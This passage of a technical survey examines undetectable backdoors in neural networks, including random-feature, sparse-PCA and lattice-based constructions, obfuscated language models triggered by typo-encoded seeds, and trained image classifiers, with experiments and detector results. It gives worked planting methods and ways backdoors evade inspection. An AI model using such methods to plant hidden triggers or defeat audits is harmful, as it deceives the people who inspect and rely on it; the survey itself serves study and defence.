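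Snoogle can keep the change to the input small by hiding the layers in a few of the input's positions and filling the others with plain Gaussian weights. For an input of *D* numbers, the theorem allows a key that changes only *D*^(1/*c*) positions, for any whole number *c*. But the proof then depends on a CLWE problem with only that many dimensions. With *D* = 10,000 and *c* = 4, the key changes ten positions, and a ten-dimensional lattice problem is easy to solve. Lattice encryption in practice uses about 500 dimensions or more. A key that changes 500 positions would have a length of at least 2√500, or about 45.

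### A variant based on sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues applied the same idea to rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are among the most common units in modern networks. They pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The network averages max(0, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) over its units and outputs "approve" if the average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle picks a secret direction ν of length 1 with only *k* non-zero entries, and draws the weights so that their variance along ν is 1 + θ instead of 1. To activate the backdoor, it adds λν to the input. This spreads out the values that enter the units, and because the units replace negative values with zero, the average rises. The backdoor can therefore change "refuse" to "approve", but not the reverse.

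For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, activating the backdoor raises it to about 1.20 for an input that barely overlaps with ν. However, an honest network's average also rises, to about 0.89, when *any* vector of length 2 is added at right angles to the input. With many units, the average depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so the honest network is hardly a usable classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues present the variant as an illustration and did not try to optimise it.

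To detect this backdoor, an inspector has to find a direction with few non-zero entries along which the weights vary too much. Statisticians call this problem *sparse principal component analysis*, or sparse PCA. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the *planted clique* problem. In that problem, a coin toss for each pair among *n* people decides whether the two know each other. Somebody may then have introduced *k* of the people to one another, and the task is to decide whether this happened. Exhaustive search can solve the problem, but most experts believe that no efficient method can when *k* is well below √*n*.

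This foundation is weaker than the lattice one. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result as ordinary computational indistinguishability, with a negligible advantage for the inspector, but simple counting gives a larger advantage. In the planted clique problem with *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 20, the introductions add about 95 acquaintances, and counting all acquaintances gives an advantage of about one percentage point. That advantage shrinks roughly like *k*²/*n*, which tends to zero as *n* grows, but far too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

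The ReLU backdoor leaks in the same way. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, an inspector who adds up the squares of all the weights gains an advantage of about 3 percentage points for θ = 0.1 and about 28 for θ = 1. Snoogle can choose a smaller θ, but the proof requires λ to exceed 1/θ, so a θ small enough to make the leak negligible would require an enormous change to the input. Very sparse keys are riskier still. With θ = 1 and *k* = 10, the weights at each of the ten secret positions have a variance of about 1.1 instead of 1. Over 10,000 units that is seven standard errors too high, so an inspector who checks one position at a time will find the key.

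### A working version in ordinary Python

Collins and colleagues, from a US National Security Agency laboratory and Old Dominion University, published an implementation of the cosine backdoor in September 2026. They found that it needs no special cryptographic software, only NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Van Harskamp had already built a white-box backdoor from the same layered distribution in 2025.

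The main network that Collins and colleagues tested had 64 inputs and 1,200 units, and was trained on 6,000 examples. Its key changed ten of the inputs. The network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a clean network. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the answers, although under the theorem practically all of them should flip. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to their tolerance, which let the shifts miss the half turn by up to a tenth of a turn. Tightening it to a thousandth of a turn raised the flip rate to 99.8%.

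When the tolerance is tight, drawing vectors and discarding those that don't fit wastes most of the draws. For the larger keys they tried, filling the 1,200 units would have taken ten to a hundred million draws. They therefore derived a formula that picks a layer at random and then a point inside it, so every draw is usable. With this method, the key flipped 99.9% of the answers.

They then looked for traces of the backdoor with six tests. Three compared the weights with Gaussian ones, and three compared the network's scores, answers and confidence with those of a clean network. None showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level. They repeated two of the tests on ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 inputs and 40 key positions, and again found no significant difference.

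The experiment by Collins and colleagues is good evidence that the code does what the theory describes, but weak evidence that the backdoor is well hidden. They used general-purpose weight tests, which should miss the backdoor anyway, and did not try a lattice algorithm. They also compared two clean networks and treated the lack of alarms as a check on the tests' sensitivity. But two clean networks come from the same distribution, so this comparison can only show that the tests don't raise false alarms. Checking sensitivity would have required a network with a known, detectable flaw. They say that the sizes they used are not necessarily secure. So ordinary programming skill is enough to plant this backdoor, but hiding it from a determined inspector would take a much larger key than the ones they tested.

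Layered noise can also do damage outside classification. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) uses it against differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record is in the data. A common method adds Gaussian noise to each published result. The paper's "Gaussian pancake mechanism" instead adds layered noise, which looks the same to anyone without the key. Someone who has the key and has narrowed the source to two nearly identical databases can subtract each database's true result from the published one and see which remainder falls on the layers. With suitable settings, this identified the right database almost every time. Unlike the finished classifier, which contains only weights, the privacy software has to contain the key in order to generate the noise, so an inspector who reads its source code can find it.

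### How much the key is worth

Any customer of Snoogle's can work out the key from one cleaned application and give it to the bank to prove that the backdoor exists, even though no efficient inspection would have found it. The bank can multiply the key with the weights of each unit. In an honest network, about one product in five would fall within 0.1 of a half-integer, so the chance that all 1,200 would is about 1 in 10⁸³⁹. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that logs its inputs might notice the same offset in many unrelated applications.

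The CLWE backdoor has a more basic problem. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that somebody without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the keyholder can do with the best that an efficient outsider can do, and the CLWE backdoor's strength is below one by this measure.

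Bogdanov and colleagues don't describe how an outsider could change the network's answer without the key, but the formula for the features suggests a way. The key must have a length of at least 2√*d*, which is 6.3 for ten positions. Adding it to an input turns a typical clock hand about six full turns and leaves it half a turn from where it started. An outsider doesn't need such precision. Once the input has moved a distance of 1, the new features are practically unrelated to the old ones, so the new answer is close to a coin toss unless the changed input happens to land near other training examples. An outsider can change a single entry by 1, run the network, and try another entry if the answer stays the same. Two attempts should be enough on average. Someone who can read the weights can also calculate the direction in which the score changes fastest, and will usually need an even smaller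 step.

The experiment by Collins and colleagues fits this explanation. A random fake key flipped 48.9% of the answers, which they took as a sign that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key, and it does. But the result also means that an outsider without the key can expect to flip any given answer within about two tries.

In a random-feature network, the backdoor needs larger changes to an input than natural adversarial examples do. This seems to contradict the claim by Goldwasser and colleagues that it needs far smaller ones, but the geometric argument behind that claim only guarantees that most inputs have an error within a distance of roughly √*d*. The backdoor needs changes smaller than that distance, but the argument doesn't rule out closer natural errors, and random-feature networks have much closer ones.

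The key is also large compared with the data. The network can learn from one applicant how to treat another only if the two lie within a few tenths of each other, because beyond that their features are unrelated. The key changes each entry it affects by about 2 on average, so a bank that checked whether every entry was in the normal range would probably notice.

The key is still convenient. The keyholder can use the same change on practically every input and doesn't need to run the model to find it, while an outsider has to search again for each application. The first backdoor to give the keyholder a large, provable advantage over everyone else was the 2026 construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, which works for deep networks.

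### Does this rule out certifying robustness?

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, whatever robust training method anyone develops. Their argument assumes that honest training produces robust models and that someone can backdoor the training method undetectably.

When an inspector can only query the model, the second premise holds for every training method, because a signature check can be added to any model. The inspector therefore cannot certify that Snoogle's model is robust with any feasible number of queries.

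The 2022 paper proves the second premise for random Fourier features, showing that an inspector who reads the weights cannot tell a backdoored network from an honest one. The proof holds even when the output layer is trained with a method that comes with a robustness guarantee. But the guarantee limits only how strongly the output reacts to changes in the *features*, and a small change to the input greatly changes all the features at once. The honest network is therefore not robust, so the first premise fails, and the theorem shows only that a backdoor can be hidden in a network that is already fragile. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that these networks have natural adversarial examples, though they cite some evidence that random hidden layers resist attacks better than fully trained ones.

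For some robust methods, the second premise must fail. Suppose a method's models come with a robustness certificate that anyone can check efficiently. Honest models pass the check, but a model fails it if changing an input within the certified distance flips the answer. Anyone who runs the check can therefore detect a backdoor that relies on such a change.

One such certificate comes from limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. If all the layers together can at most double a distance and the score on some input is 3, no change shorter than 1.5 can reverse the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues list several training methods that enforce such limits. Another kind of certificate comes from running the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and taking a majority vote. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) gives the theorem, which is due to Cohen, Rosenfeld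 and Kolter. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the noisy copies get the winning answer, the vote cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, that distance is about 1.16. This holds for any model, including a backdoored one, and the bank needs only black-box access to estimate *p*. It doesn't conflict with the limit on queries, because the certificate applies to the majority vote the bank computes, not to the model Snoogle delivered.

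Some training methods make models robust without producing a certificate that others can check. A common example is adversarial training, in which the program trains on the worst nearby inputs it can find. For these methods, the 2022 paper proves that queries cannot establish robustness, but it does not prove that reading the weights would also fail.

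## Deep networks whose backdoored and clean weights are statistically close

A limit on how far a network can stretch distances protects the bank against small changes that flip an answer, but not against large changes that the network ignores. Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor at the ICML conference in 2026 that lets its owner make such large changes. It works in networks with many layers and is statistically undetectable, so even inspectors with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect it.

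### Changes that the network ignores

Two very different inputs to which a network gives nearly the same output are an *invariance-based adversarial example*. Formally, two different inputs *x* and *x′* are a δ-colliding pair for a model *M* if

‖*M*(*x′*) − *M*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ.

The smaller δ is, the stronger the adversarial example.

Collisions matter when a model outputs an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, and other software acts on the distances between embeddings. If the model outputs only a label, a collision means little because any two approved applications get the same label anyway.

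Suppose a bank's fraud monitor describes each customer's month by 1,000 whole numbers, such as the number of payments to each type of shop. A network with 50 units in its first layer turns these numbers into an embedding, and the monitor raises an alarm if the embedding has moved far since last month. Snoogle trained the network and knows a secret pattern of 1,000 plus and minus signs. An account thief who buys the pattern raises each count by 5 where the sign is plus and lowers it by 5 where the sign is minus. An ordinary change of that size would typically shift each first-layer value by about 158. This one shifts each value by less than 0.001, so the monitor raises no alarm.

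Snoogle can add or subtract multiples of the pattern, but because the pattern is the same for every input, it cannot make two customers of its choice look alike.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues show that random Fourier features allow a similar trick. If Snoogle picks weights whose product with the key is close to a whole number instead of a half-integer, adding the key to an input shifts each feature's cosine by nearly a whole number of periods and leaves the answer unchanged.

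### Which networks the proof covers

The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues has three conditions:

1. The first layer is a frozen, compressing Gaussian matrix. It multiplies an input of *n* numbers by a table of *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The entries come from the standard bell curve, and training never changes them.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. Their *distortion* β is the greatest factor by which they can stretch a distance, divided by the smallest.
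3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind are a standard tool for shrinking data. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that random projections approximately preserve the distances within a fixed set of points, even if *m* grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. But *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this holds only for points chosen without looking at the matrix. Anyone who can read the matrix can use school algebra to find a change to the input that the matrix maps to exactly zero, because there are more unknowns than equations.

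This shortcut fails when the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. The algebraic solution generally has fractional entries. Rounding them spoils the cancellation, and scaling them up until they are nearly whole takes them out of range.

The condition on later layers keeps outsiders from finding collisions elsewhere in the network. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so it can give different inputs the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues use *leaky* ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number such as 0.01. No later layer can have fewer units than the one before it, which excludes the usual image classifier with ten outputs for ten classes. Snoogle's key would still produce collisions in such a classifier, but the proof would no longer show that outsiders can't find equally good ones.

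Bogdanov and colleagues call this "a large class" of deep networks and point to precedents for each condition. Alam and Saalmann write that white-box undetectable backdoors are known for "a limited class of models", in their notes on a lecture by Vafa, who co-wrote the paper. "Limited" seems closer for networks in use. Bounded whole-number inputs are common, but most deep networks train their first layer, and many contain steps that merge different inputs, such as averaging over blocks of pixels. Bogdanov and colleagues say that other recent work, including *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, targets more practical image classifiers.

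### How Snoogle plants the key

Snoogle first chooses the backdoor key *z*, a list of *n* entries that are each +1 or −1 at random. It then draws the rows of the matrix so that each row *a*ᵢ nearly cancels the key:

|⟨*a*ᵢ, *z*⟩| ≤ κ√*n*.

For an ordinary Gaussian row, this product is typically about √*n* in size, so κ is roughly the fraction that Snoogle leaves over.

Snoogle can draw an ordinary row and adjust it, because drawing rows until one fits would take too long when κ is tiny. For example, suppose the row is (0.9, −0.4, 1.1, 0.2) and the key is (+1, −1, −1, +1). Their product is 0.4. Subtracting 0.1 times the key from the row gives (0.8, −0.3, 1.2, 0.1), whose product with the key is zero. The input (5, 7, 2, 9) and the same input plus the key, (6, 6, 1, 10), now both produce 5.2. In the real construction, Snoogle aims for a tiny random number instead of exactly zero. With 1,000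 entries, each weight typically changes by about 0.03, while the weights themselves are around 1 in size.

Snoogle then trains the later layers honestly. Adding *z* to an input barely changes what the later layers receive from the first. As with the random-feature backdoor, a single activated input reveals the key.

### Why the matrix still looks Gaussian

The adjusted matrix does not follow exactly the same distribution as an honest one. A list of +1s and −1s is a *solution* of a matrix if its inner product with every row is within κ√*n* of zero. Snoogle could have produced a given matrix from any of its solutions. Snoogle is therefore twice as likely as honest sampling to produce a matrix with twice the average number of solutions, and it never produces a matrix with none. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the two distributions would be identical.

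So the proof has to show that the number of solutions, *N*, is rarely far from its average. It compares the average of *N*², which is the average number of pairs of solutions, with the square of the average of *N*. The two would be equal if knowing that one list is a solution didn't change the probability that any other list is one. Pairs of lists that agree in almost every position are strongly dependent but rare. Most pairs agree in about half their positions and are very weakly dependent, but there are so many of them that they cause most of the variation in *N*. The average of *N*² exceeds the square of the average by a fraction of about *m*/*n* times a logarithm. Standard inequalities then bound the total variation distance by roughly the square root of this fraction.

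In cryptographic schemes with similar built-in secrets, algebraic symmetry keeps the number of solutions nearly constant. Neural networks calculate with ordinary decimal numbers and lack this symmetry, so Bogdanov and colleagues needed a new argument.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Backdoor strength*, on which the random-feature backdoor scores below one, is a ratio of two distances:

strength = (smallest output distance an efficient outsider can reach) / (largest output distance after adding *z*).

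The outsider can read all the weights and choose any pair of inputs, while the keyholder's figure is for the worst input. A strength above 1 means the key gives its owner something nobody else can get.

Theorem 7 of the 2026 paper states that any efficient training method for networks that meet the three conditions has a backdoored version with two properties, up to constants and logarithms:

- The total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored network, with all weights included, is at most √(*m*/*n*).
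- The backdoor strength is at least 2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · β), if standard lattice problems are hard (the assumption behind LWE).

The bound on the distance requires only the first condition. Honest and malicious training differ only in the first-layer matrix, and applying the same steps to two nearly identical distributions cannot increase the distance between them.

For the fraud monitor, *m* = 50 and *n* = 1,000. If we drop constants and logarithms and set β = 1, the distance is about √0.05 = 0.22 and the strength is 2²⁰ / √50,000, or about 4,700.

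Depth reduces the guaranteed strength quickly. A leaky ReLU with the common setting of 0.01 can shrink some distances a hundredfold, so each layer of leaky ReLUs can multiply β by 100. Two such layers reduce the 4,700 to about 0.5, which is too small to give any guarantee. A deep network needs a first layer that compresses more. With *n* = 10,000, *m* = 100 and ten layers of leaky ReLUs, the formula gives a strength of about 13 million if the weights of the later layers cause no distortion of their own.

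The hardness result behind the strength comes from *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025), which shows how to turn any lattice into a random-looking matrix. A list of +1s and −1s that this matrix maps close to zero yields a lattice vector shorter than those already known. An efficient algorithm for finding such lists would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to lists of larger whole numbers.

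The lattices in this argument have *m* dimensions, and 50-dimensional lattice problems are easy. An outsider with good lattice software might do much better than the formula suggests, so the figure of 4,700 illustrates the formula but isn't a security level. With the roughly 500 dimensions that lattice encryption uses, the same compression would require 10,000 inputs, and the formula would give a strength of about 470.

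### What "undetectable" means here

The statistical distance between backdoored and clean weights falls slowly as compression increases. Halving it requires four times as many inputs per first-layer unit, and reducing it to one in a million would require a trillion inputs per unit.

Bogdanov and colleagues also give a fast test that comes close to the limit. Making a row cancel *z* removes one of the *n* directions in which the row can vary, so the squares of the weights add up to slightly less, on average, than in a clean network. In the fraud monitor, the expected total is 49,950 instead of 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 316. The table shows the test's approximate advantage at different levels of compression.

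| Inputs per first-layer unit (*n*/*m*) | √(*m*/*n*) | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 6 points |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 points |

Other tests may do better. For the fraud monitor and a κ of about two millionths, the inequalities in the proof limit any test's advantage to about 27 percentage points. So the best possible advantage is between 6 and 27 points.

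An advantage of six percentage points hardly helps a bank checking one network. A test that flags totals below 49,975 would flag about 53% of backdoored networks and about 47% of clean ones. If the bank initially thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor, a flag would raise that to about 11% and a pass would lower it to about 9%.

But small advantages add up over many networks. If Snoogle backdoored the networks of 400 customers in this way, their pooled total would fall about three standard deviations short, which would be hard to explain as chance. The 2022 definition requires the advantage to be negligible, and a negligible advantage could not add up like this over any feasible number of networks.

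This backdoor is therefore detectable by the 2022 definition. Bogdanov and colleagues use "undetectable" to mean that the statistical distance between backdoored and clean weights tends to zero as networks grow and compress more. Their guarantee would hold even if every assumption about lattices failed, but the backdoor would then lose its strength.

### Why finding a collision does not prove tampering

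With unlimited time, an inspector could try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists of +1s and −1s on the fraud monitor's first layer. For a κ of about two millionths, an untampered matrix has about 14 billion solutions on average, so the inspector would expect to find many whether or not Snoogle had tampered with the layer.

The inspector also could not tell which solution Snoogle had planted, because each solution is equally likely to be the key given the matrix. The best possible test would count all the solutions and flag matrices with unusually many, but the total variation distance limits how well even this test can distinguish backdoored matrices from clean ones.

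Snoogle's advantage is therefore that it knows a solution. The best efficient algorithms find lists that the matrix cancels to around a fifth of the normal size, ignoring constants, while Snoogle can plant solutions that the matrix cancels to around a millionth of the normal size.

If the key leaks, anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs. Nobody can feasibly find such a key in an honestly trained network, so a working key is strong evidence that somebody planted it. For the same reason, a trainer could use the key to prove that they trained the model.

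### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 784-pixel grayscale images of clothing in ten categories. The frozen first layer had 256 units. They trained the network to produce embeddings, with a penalty that kept the later layers from distorting distances. A simple classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. A network that meets the three conditions can therefore still learn something useful.

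Adding the key once changes each pixel by only one brightness level, so they added a multiple of it for a larger change. They first had to make the pictures greyer to keep the altered pixels within the allowed range, and accuracy dropped to about 86.5%. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered copy than to that of another ankle boot.

They report that the key can bring colliding pairs orders of magnitude closer than other pictures of the same category, but they didn't calculate the total variation distance for this network. The network has only about three inputs per first-layer unit, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and the formula for strength gives about 0.02. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size.

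In a separate test, they looked for competing collisions in single-layer networks with 100 inputs. They planted a key and ran three simple algorithms that search for lists of −1s, 0s and +1s. The first picks the shortest column of the matrix, which amounts to changing one input by 1. The second goes through the columns in turn, choosing each entry to keep the running total small. The third finds a list that the matrix maps exactly to zero, then rounds each entry to −1, 0 or +1. The table shows the size of the product of the matrix and each list, using the best of 100 runs for the second and third algorithms.

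| First-layer units | Planted key | Shortest column | Running total | Exact solution, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best algorithm left a remainder 190 to 390 million times larger than the planted key did. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly a billion.

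A more serious threat is LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, because an extremely good key stands out as an unusually short vector. In tests with up to 50 inputs and about 3.3 inputs per unit, LLL failed to find the key as long as κ was at least 10^(−*m*/3), or 10⁻⁵ for 15 units. The researchers expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger networks, but that is weak reassurance because an attacker can calculate with more digits. They also report no tests of BKZ, a stronger relative of LLL.

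They also tested whether the rows of one backdoored matrix looked Gaussian, and every row passed with a p-value above 0.1. This is only weak evidence that the key is well hidden, because the test checks each row's entries without using the signs in *z*.

The keys in these collision tests were far stronger than statistical closeness allows. With 100 inputs and 10 units, honest matrices have solutions only down to a κ of about a thousandth, and the planted key's κ was about a million times smaller. An honest matrix would almost never have a solution that good, so an inspector with unlimited time who found one would have proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically hidden. They think it plausible that no efficient test can detect them, but leave the question open.

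## Inspecting pre-trained image networks and language models

The white-box backdoors described so far all hide in a layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Such layers are rare in the image classifiers and language models that people download, because training has shaped most of the weights, and nobody can write down the distribution those weights follow. A proof of undetectability needs a clean reference distribution, so a proof that covers these models has to supply one. Two groups supplied one, and a third left the distribution unknown and offered a conjecture instead of a proof.

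### If honest developers scrambled their models too

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) assumes that honest developers obfuscate every model before they release it. They train a network however they like and translate it into a Boolean circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. They then scramble the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation and translate the result back into a network. The translation rounds numbers, so the new network matches the old one only approximately, but the developers can choose the precision.

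If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, any training method followed by this step provably has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

To hide a program that behaves differently on triggers, Kalavasis and colleagues use a *pseudorandom generator*, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into one twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. The backdoor opens only if the input contains a seed that stretches to a target string stored in the program. The proof compares three programs:

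1. the clean program;
2. the same program with a check whose target is a truly random string;
3. the same program with a check whose target comes from a secret seed.

With 128-bit seeds, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible targets have a matching seed. A random target therefore has one with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, and the check in program 2 almost certainly never opens. Programs 1 and 2 then behave identically, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. Programs 2 and 3 differ only in a string that nobody can efficiently tell from random. It follows that no efficient inspector can tell program 1 from program 3, although program 3 has a working backdoor. (Obfuscation also requires programs of equal size, so honest developers would have to pad theirs to leave room for a check they don't use.)

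A hard logic puzzle could not replace the generator, because undetectability has to hold against every efficient inspector. Even if puzzles are hard in general, a particular one is easy for an inspector who happens to have its solution. The program also checks a digital signature to make the backdoor non-replicable. Someone who has seen a trigger knows the seed but still cannot sign a new input.

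The classifier version hides the seed and signature in the low-order digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a *steganographic function*, a way to hide a message in a prompt and read it out again. In their example, a common typo stands for 1 and the correct spelling for 0, so a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 128 words that have a plausible typo. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the malicious one answers when the prompt carries the seed. The proof of undetectability carries over, but non-replicability does not, because it is unclear which part of a text the owner should sign. Anyone who can decode one activated prompt can therefore reuse its seed.

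Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscation is too slow, though better algorithms might one day fix this. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical, and they leave open whether a tool weaker and faster than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough.

The objection that honest developers don't obfuscate matters more to an inspector. Published weights are normally readable, so an obfuscated network would stand out and the bank could refuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest developers have reasons to obfuscate, since it would protect their trade secrets and training data while letting customers run the model on their own machines. Software companies similarly ship compiled programs without the source code. If obfuscation became common, the theorem would apply to real products. A bank that accepted an obfuscated model would have the weights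 but could learn little more from them than from the model's answers. Anyone relying on weight inspection should therefore insist on unobfuscated weights.

### Hiding a direction in a trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, describes a backdoor that does not use obfuscation. The tamperer starts with a trained image classifier of the kind anyone can download from a public site such as Hugging Face. The classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and one or more final layers, which turn that list into a score for each class. The tamperer changes only the final layers.

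The change is random noise spread evenly over all directions, plus extra variation along one secret direction. A faint pattern added to a picture pushes the encoder's output along that direction and raises the score of the class the tamperer wants. The clean reference models are copies of the original classifier with only the noise added. To tell the two kinds of model apart, an inspector has to solve sparse PCA, the problem behind the 2022 ReLU backdoor.

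In the theorem, *d* is the number of weights feeding each unit, *t* is the number of units whose weights the tamperer changes in a layer, and *k* is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction. The ratio θ compares the variance of the extra variation with that of the noise in any one direction. If sparse PCA is hard and

θ = *o*(*k*√(log *d* / *t*)),

meaning that θ becomes vanishingly small compared with the expression in brackets as *d* grows, then the advantage of every efficient inspector tends to zero. As with the ReLU backdoor, it need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

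The proof shows that an inspector who can detect the backdoor can be used to solve sparse PCA, which here means telling whether a batch of vectors is pure noise or noise with a hidden direction. The solver adds the vectors to the trained classifier's weights and gives the resulting model to the inspector. Pure noise produces a reference model and noise with a hidden direction produces a backdoored one, so the inspector's verdict identifies the type of vectors. For a network with several final layers, the proof applies this argument to one layer at a time. The solver knows the original weights, so the guarantee also covers an inspector who has them.

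### Attack success, accuracy and three detectors

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success |
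|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
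| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

On traffic signs, success varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points.

The loss of accuracy makes many of these backdoors detectable. On CIFAR-10, clean ResNet-18 networks averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while backdoored ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If both follow bell curves, an inspector who flags every network below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flag well under 1% of the clean ones. The inspector would need to know how accurate a clean ResNet-18 should be, but can find out by training a few. The vision transformers lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so the same test would be much weaker for them.

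Choudhary and colleagues looked for backdoors with three published tools that try to reconstruct a trigger, rather than using accuracy as a detector. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the network assign other pictures to that class, and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE looks for the trigger's effect on the numbers inside the network. UNICORN searches both the pictures and those internal numbers. They ran each tool on ten backdoored models and ten reference models for each of the nine combinations of network and pictures. The average absolute difference between the alarm rates for backdoored and reference models was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall.

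Averages of this kind are hard to interpret. With only ten models on each side, chance alone produces differences, and ignoring their sign stops them from cancelling out. The total number of alarms across all nine combinations is easier to interpret.

| Detector | Alarms, 90 backdoored models | Alarms, 90 reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

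Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than guessing. In most settings, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none. UNICORN probably did better than guessing. It flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 reference models, a gap that would arise by chance only about once in 40 or 50 trials. In its two best settings, the share of backdoored models it flagged was 0.50 higher than the share of reference models. On the traffic signs, for example, it flagged five of the ten backdoored vision transformers and none of the reference ones. Overall, it missed more than two-thirds of the backdoored models.

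Fine-tuning, a little further training on clean pictures, worked on some models but not others. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers for 20 passes over 390 to 730 pictures. The trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers and from 75.0% to 4.9% for the ConvNet on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it stayed above 99% for both the ConvNet and the vision transformer. Accuracy recovered quickly whether or not the backdoor survived. The CIFAR-10 ConvNet was back to 79.1% accuracy after one pass with its backdoor intact, so a customer could easily take the recovery as a sign that the backdoor was gone.

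### The tested backdoors are too strong for the theorem

The theorem requires θ/*k* to be far below √(log *d* / *t*). For ResNet-18, with 512 weights per unit and ten altered units, that limit is about 0.8. In the experiments, θ/*k* was between 419 and 1,164 for ResNet-18, and at least 128 for every network.

Even at the lowest ResNet-18 value, θ is about 9,200, because *k* is 22. If the noise has a variance of 1 in each of the 512 directions, its total variance is 512, while the secret direction alone adds about 9,200. Around 95% of the total change to the weights therefore lies along a single line. An inspector with the original classifier could subtract its weights and find that most of the ten differences were almost parallel. The theorem is supposed to cover this inspector, so it cannot apply to these models. An inspector without the original must also account for the natural variation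 in trained weights, and the detector results are evidence only about that harder task.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/*k* does not grow with the width of the layer, which is compatible with a condition about very wide layers. But the logarithm grows extremely slowly. With ten altered units, *d* would need more than 760,000 digits before the limit reached 419. The researchers report no experiment with a θ small enough for the theorem at realistic sizes, so it remains open whether a backdoor that weak would work. Because the theorem covers weak signals while the experiments used strong ones, together they don't yet provide a working backdoor that is provably hidden.

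### Amplifying a direction the network already has

Also in May 2026, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, proposed a backdoor that uses structure the network already has instead of adding foreign structure. Any network that can tell deer from horses has an internal direction that leads from one to the other. The tamperer strengthens a sparse version of such a direction in the last part of the network, so that adding a faint pattern to an image of a deer can make the network classify it as a horse. The backdoor works for one chosen pair of classes.

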